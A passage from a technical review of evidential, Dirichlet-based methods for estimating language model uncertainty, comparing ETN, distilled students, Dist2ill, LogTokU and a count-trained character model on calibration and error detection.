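Only the last two steps repeat, and they take very little computation. For example, if the logits are (4, 1, 0, 0) and b is 1 for every letter, a scaling factor of 1 gives parameters of (5.0, 2.3, 1.7, 1.7). Letter A then has a probability of 0.47, and the vacuity is 0.37. A scaling factor of 5 gives parameters of (21.0, 6.0, 1.7, 1.7), which raises the probability of A to 0.69 and lowers the vacuity to 0.13. The order of the letters stays the same, so ETN keeps the model's accuracy. Chun and colleagues also tried a separate factor for each letter and a full matrix, but these often reduced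 accuracy.

Chun and colleagues prove that minimizing the cross-entropy loss does not determine the concentration, so the scaling has to depend on the question. ETN sets the concentration using the same kind of fixed target as other evidential losses. The target for the correct letter is about 10,000 units of evidence on every training question, whether the model has seen many similar questions or none. The objection that the loss cannot measure lack of knowledge therefore still applies.

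ETN's scores also fit this objection. Its top probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than its concentration did on both datasets. Top probability also did better when Chun and colleagues tested whether the scores could separate these questions from MMLU questions on mathematics, computer science and health. On OpenBookQA, ETN's top probability had an AUPR of 91.7%, against 89.8% for its mutual information and 90.9% for its differential entropy. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 89.8% without evidential training. The benefit of ETN therefore comes mostly from better-scaled probabilities.

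Dropout matched or beat ETN in several cases. The two nearly tied on RACE accuracy and on detecting errors on OpenBookQA. Dropout's mutual information separated RACE from MMLU with an AUPR of 96.3%, compared with 94.5% for ETN. But ETN was clearly better at separating OpenBookQA from MMLU, with 89.8% against 82.4%. Dropout needs repeated passes through the whole model, so ETN's main advantage is speed.

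### Copying a sampled teacher

Distillation trains the student on a probability distribution instead of a single label, which avoids the problem that labels do not determine the concentration. In *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025) distilled two kinds of teacher into single-pass versions of Mistral 7B. One teacher takes a weighted average of the answers to 10 to 20 differently worded prompts for the same question. The other draws 10,000 sets of adapter weights from a Laplace approximation.

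For each training text, the teacher supplies one list of class probabilities for each prompt or weight sample. Nemani and colleagues trained one student to output a Dirichlet that makes these lists as likely as possible, and another to output ordinary softmax probabilities that match the average of the lists. Only the Dirichlet student can in principle learn how much the lists vary.

Both students are much faster than the teacher. On a set of Amazon reviews, the prompt ensemble took 4,336 seconds and the Dirichlet student took 252. The speed-up ranged from 11 to 36 times across the four datasets. The table shows the calibration error (ECE) of each model.

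| Dataset | Prompt teacher | Dirichlet student | Softmax student | Laplace teacher | Dirichlet student | Softmax student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| SST2 (film reviews) | 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| YouTube comments | 0.031 | 0.097 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| Yahoo Answers (10 topics) | 0.194 | 0.042 | 0.123 | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.009 |

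The students often match or beat their teachers, and their accuracy also stays close or improves. But the Dirichlet student has no consistent advantage over the softmax student. Its calibration error is lower on three datasets with the prompt teacher but on only one with the Laplace teacher.

Good calibration also doesn't show that the student's concentration is informative. In another test, Nemani and colleagues forced the Dirichlet student to use the same concentration, five times the number of classes, for every text. A fixed concentration cannot distinguish a familiar text from an unfamiliar one, yet it lowered the calibration error on SST2 from 0.019 to 0.003 and on YouTube comments from 0.021 to 0.018. It raised the error on the other two datasets.

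The test on unfamiliar text gives more direct evidence of what the student learned. Nemani and colleagues distilled the prompt teacher on Amazon reviews, then tested both models on texts from the other datasets. The student and the teacher detected YouTube comments about equally well by epistemic uncertainty, with AUROCs of 90% and 89%. However, the teacher's average uncertainty was 0.08 epistemic and 0.17 aleatoric, while the student's was 0.03 and 0.57. The student's uncertainty did rise on the unfamiliar comments, but almost all of the increase was in the aleatoric part, which should reflect ambiguity.

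On film reviews, the student's epistemic uncertainty had an AUROC of 82% while the teacher's was 47%, so the student could not have learned this ability from the teacher's disagreement. Nemani and colleagues attribute it to side effects of early stopping or of the Dirichlet output. The student's AUROC of 100% for total uncertainty on Yahoo questions is even less informative, because those questions have ten possible classes instead of two, and entropy can reach 2.3 with ten classes but only 0.69 with two.

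In *Dist2ill*, Zhao, Tsang and colleagues (2025) leave out the Dirichlet for classification and train a softmax student to copy the average prediction of a Bayesian teacher. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on six commonsense question sets. On OpenBookQA, the calibration error was 9.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, 2.9% for the teacher with ten weight samples and 2.6% for the student. The student had a lower calibration error than its teacher on five of the six sets. A sampling method did better than the student on three sets, although Zhao and colleagues claim the best calibration on all six.

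The OpenBookQA student answered only about 40% of college chemistry and physics questions correctly, slightly fewer than a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning. But its calibration error was 14% on chemistry and 16% on physics, compared with 32% and 38% for ordinary fine-tuning, so its stated confidence was more reliable on these unfamiliar questions. The student still reports only one probability per answer, which can't show whether a low probability comes from an ambiguous question or from missing knowledge.

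### Reading evidence from existing logits

One approach requires no training. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* that a language model may give each correct next token a low probability when many tokens are correct. When they asked a Llama 2 model to name a US president, the most likely first name had a probability of only 0.377, although the model had learned the names of many presidents. They argue that softmax discards the information needed to distinguish this case from one in which the model hasn't learned an answer.

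Their method, LogTokU, treats the K largest logits at each position as Dirichlet parameters αₖ. It uses the average entropy under the Dirichlet as aleatoric uncertainty (AU), and defines epistemic uncertainty (EU) as

EU = K / Σₖ (αₖ + 1)

LogTokU scores a token's reliability as 1/(AU × EU) and an answer's reliability as the average score of its least reliable tokens. High AU with low EU means the model has learned several suitable continuations, so LogTokU does not mark a comma as unreliable just because another word could have come next.

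Ma and colleagues tested the score on TruthfulQA with six Llama models. Its AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 69.7% to 79.8%, 2.4 to 7.5 points above token entropy's. Semantic entropy's was 49% to 63%. In a second test, the models labelled the emotions in tweets and could add a second label depending on the uncertainty score. LogTokU gave the best balance between adding correct labels and avoiding errors for every model.

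Interpreting logits as evidence has a basic problem, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Ma and colleagues give the example of logits (20, 18) and (30, 28), which both produce probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, but LogTokU's epistemic uncertainty is 0.050 for the first pair and 0.033 for the second. Its aleatoric uncertainty is 0.68 in both cases, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two options, because it treats the two logits in each pair as almost equal evidence. The entropy of the softmax probabilities is only 0.37.

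Ma and colleagues reply that training constrains the level of the logits, but the cross-entropy loss does not depend on that level. They rewrite the loss as an evidential loss plus other terms, which they interpret as a penalty on large logits. The rewriting only adds and subtracts the same quantities, so adding 10 to every logit changes the individual terms but not their sum. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit for token k is the predicted probability of k, minus 1 if k is the correct token. These values always sum to zero across tokens, so the loss never pushes all the logits up or down together. Changes in the weights can still shift all the logits as a side effect, but the shift does not change the loss.

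Another possible reason the score works is that the largest logits also reflect how far the best candidates stand above the rest of the vocabulary, which softmax preserves in the tiny probabilities of the other tokens. Subtracting the average logit of the whole vocabulary before computing the score would test this explanation by removing the arbitrary overall level of the logits.

Another method casts further doubt on large logits as a sign of knowledge. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) also measures the size of the largest logits at each position, and averages it over the tokens where it is highest. It treats a higher average as a sign that the answer is less reliable, whereas LogTokU treats larger logits as a sign of reliability. The paper reports that its score was the best or close to the best on most combinations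 of model and dataset, in a comparison that included LogTokU. If both descriptions are accurate, the size of the logits can help to rank answers, but whether larger logits indicate a more or less reliable answer depends on the models, the data and the way the score combines tokens.

### Training on actual counts

None of these methods compares the reported evidence with the amount of training data behind a prediction. Wang made this comparison with a language model small enough for him to count the data exactly. The model has two transformer layers and predicts the next character of *Moby-Dick* from the preceding eight. The training text has about a million characters and 511,526 different eight-character contexts.

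The network predicts the probabilities m and the concentration S from the same hidden state h:

m = softmax(W h), S = 4.8 + exp(w·h + b), and the Dirichlet parameters are S·m

Changing S therefore never changes the predicted probabilities. S is at least 4.8, which is 0.1 for each of the 48 characters. For a context x that occurs n(x) times in the training text, the target for S is 4.8 + n(x), and the count loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of S and its target. For example, if the characters "moby dic" occurred 80 times, the target would be 84.8.

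Wang withheld the count loss for 20% of the contexts but still trained the model to predict the characters that follow them. A model that estimates their counts correctly must have generalized from other contexts. He compared six versions of the model, each trained with five random seeds. In the table, accuracy and AUROC are measured on test chapters, and the other results on the withheld contexts. The AUROC measures how well vacuity, or entropy for ordinary training, detects contexts that never occur in the training text.

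| Training | Accuracy | Partial correlation with count | Matched pairs ranked correctly | AUROC for unseen contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 48.7% | – | – | 0.490 |
| Cross-entropy, S left free | 48.7% | 0.001 | 51.5% | 0.507 |
| Cross-entropy plus count loss | 48.3% | 0.201 | 82.2% | 0.772 |
| Standard evidential loss | 44.5% | 0.001 | 53.4% | 0.508 |
| Evidential loss plus count loss | 44.1% | 0.022 | 58.3% | 0.562 |
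| Evidential loss, each parameter at least 1 | 48.9% | −0.036 | 55.3% | 0.522 |

With the standard evidential loss, the concentration carried essentially no information about the counts beyond the model's confidence. Training on the counts gave a clear signal but slightly reduced accuracy. The effect is moderate, since a partial correlation of 0.201 leaves most of the variation in the counts unexplained.

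Combining the count loss with the evidential loss worked poorly at the same weight. In a follow-up with one seed, Wang raised the weight of the count loss from 0.3 to 10. The partial correlation rose to 0.133, but accuracy fell to 33.6%. A model trained with the evidential loss can therefore learn the counts, but only by predicting less accurately.

The model trained on counts detected unseen contexts about as well as a nearest-neighbour search over 50,000 stored hidden states, which had an AUROC of 0.769. The search has to store at least 600,000 numbers, while the model adds 65. Looking up each context in the training text would detect unseen contexts perfectly, but it requires access to that text.

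It's unclear how the model generalizes to withheld contexts. Wang checked whether it did better on contexts whose endings it had seen with a count label, or whose hidden states were close to stored ones. Performance showed no steady trend with either factor, though the model did somewhat worse on the contexts with the shortest known endings. The hidden states came from a different network and were compressed to 12 dimensions, so the hidden-state check could have missed an effect.

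### Five tests for a measure of evidence

Wang proposes five tests as a minimum for any claim that concentration measures epistemic uncertainty:

1. **Control for confidence.** Compute the correlation between the concentration and the counts after removing what the entropy and the top probability already explain. In an earlier pilot, a strong raw correlation fell to about zero once Wang added this control and made the contexts share linguistic structure.
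2. **Compare matched pairs.** Choose two contexts with the same predicted character and nearly the same confidence, one that occurs at most twice and one that occurs at least 20 times. The frequent one should get the higher concentration. Chance is 50%.
3. **Withhold some evidence labels.** Otherwise the network could simply memorize the counts.
4. **Compare with a constant.** A model that gave every context the same concentration had a smaller error than the trained one, with a root-mean-square error of 0.304 against 0.575 on the logarithmic scale. Most contexts are rare, so a typical rare value is nearly right for them. When rare and frequent contexts counted equally, the trained model won, with 1.03 against 1.67.
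5. **Test a decision.** Check whether the score helps to identify the predictions that a system should withhold.

The model trained on counts passed the first three tests, had a mixed result on the fourth and failed the fifth. Wang measured the fifth with the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. Withholding the predictions with the highest entropy first gave 0.283. Withholding those with the highest vacuity first gave 0.515, almost no better than withholding predictions at random, which would give about 0.517, the model's overall error rate. When Wang used validation data to choose a mixture of the two scores, the best mixture put all the weight on entropy.

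This is because about 56% of the errors occurred in contexts that appear in the training text, and 12% in contexts that appear there at least 20 times. For instance, many letters could follow "and the ", however often the phrase appears in the training text.

The experiment is narrow, using one novel, one very small model and single characters instead of tokens. The correlations and matched pairs cover only contexts that occur at least twice and are followed by the same character at least 90% of the time, which excludes most ambiguous contexts. Wang discloses that ChatGPT and Claude assisted with the simulation, analysis and writing. The failure of the standard evidential loss fits the earlier mathematical results, so it is likely to hold more widely. The success of count training is harder to extend to a commercial model, because most passages of ordinary length occur only once in any training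 text, so nearly all exact-match counts would be 0 or 1.

### Answers longer than one letter

A Dirichlet suits answer letters better than free text because the model makes one prediction for the whole answer and each meaning has exactly one label. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes that token-level scores, including LogTokU, suit single-token tasks such as multiple choice, and that they can score a longer output by its last token. In a written answer, though, the last token is often a full stop. LogTokU instead averages over the least reliable tokens, but it still doesn't account for different wordings of the same answer.

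Dist2ill comes closest to training a model to report its uncertainty about a longer answer. Zhao and colleagues use maths problems, which need several lines of reasoning but have a short final answer that a program can compare. The training has three steps:

1. Sample many solutions to each training problem from the model and count how often each final answer occurs.
2. Keep the K most frequent answers with their shares, and group the rest as "others". If six of ten solutions end in 42, three in 40 and one in 7, then with K = 2 the target is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.
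3. Train the model to write one solution for each of these answers in a single output. A small extra network reads the hidden state after each solution and learns to predict the shares.

The targets depend on the model's consistency, so Zhao and colleagues first checked whether consistency was a good guide to correctness. They sampled solutions to 10,000 maths problems from eight models. With enough samples, the calibration error of the shares fell below 10% for most models.

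The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on the 500 problems in MATH-500 and on the much harder AIME competition problems from 2024 and 2025. Calibration errors are in percent.

| Method | Tokens per MATH problem | Calibration error, MATH-500 | Calibration error, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, treated as certain | 754 | 16.4 | 83.3 |
| Prompt for several answers with probabilities | 452 | 39.9 | 87.5 |
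| Dist2ill, one output | 1,013 | 9.0 | 40.2 |
| Three sampled solutions | 2,057 | 9.6 | 43.5 |
| 100 sampled solutions | – | 3.2 | 19.5 |

One Dist2ill output is about as well calibrated as three separate solutions and needs half as many tokens. However, it is less accurate: its top three answers included a correct one on 79.8% of MATH problems, while a single ordinary solution was correct on 83.6%. On AIME, its reported confidence is still far from the actual success rate, with an error of 40%. Even confidence estimated from 100 samples was off by 19.5 points there, so the model's consistency across samples is a poor training target for problems that it usually gets wrong. A model that makes the same mistake in most samples would learn to report high confidence in it.

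For free-text answers, the evidence is limited to scores computed from existing logits. Zhu and colleagues tested their scores on questions about stories, news articles and medical records. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) applies the idea to models whose logits are not available. The method trains a second model to reproduce the answers and uses that model's largest logits as Dirichlet evidence. Those logits reflect the second model's training, and it may have learned more or less about the subject than the model that wrote the answer.

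None of these studies trained a model to report evidence for a free-text answer and then checked the reported amount against the training data. The case for multiple choice is also weaker than the calibration results suggest, because the gains come mainly from better probabilities. In Chun and colleagues' tests, the top probability always detected errors better than the concentration did. Sampling remains the stronger approach for generated answers, as Ou and colleagues found on trivia, maths and programming tasks.

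An evidential model for free text would first need a training target that matters to its users. Wang suggests three: whether the answer can be traced to retrieved documents, how much training text has a similar meaning, and how often answers of that kind are wrong. Only the last directly predicts mistakes, and a classifier trained on correctness labels can already estimate it without a Dirichlet distribution.
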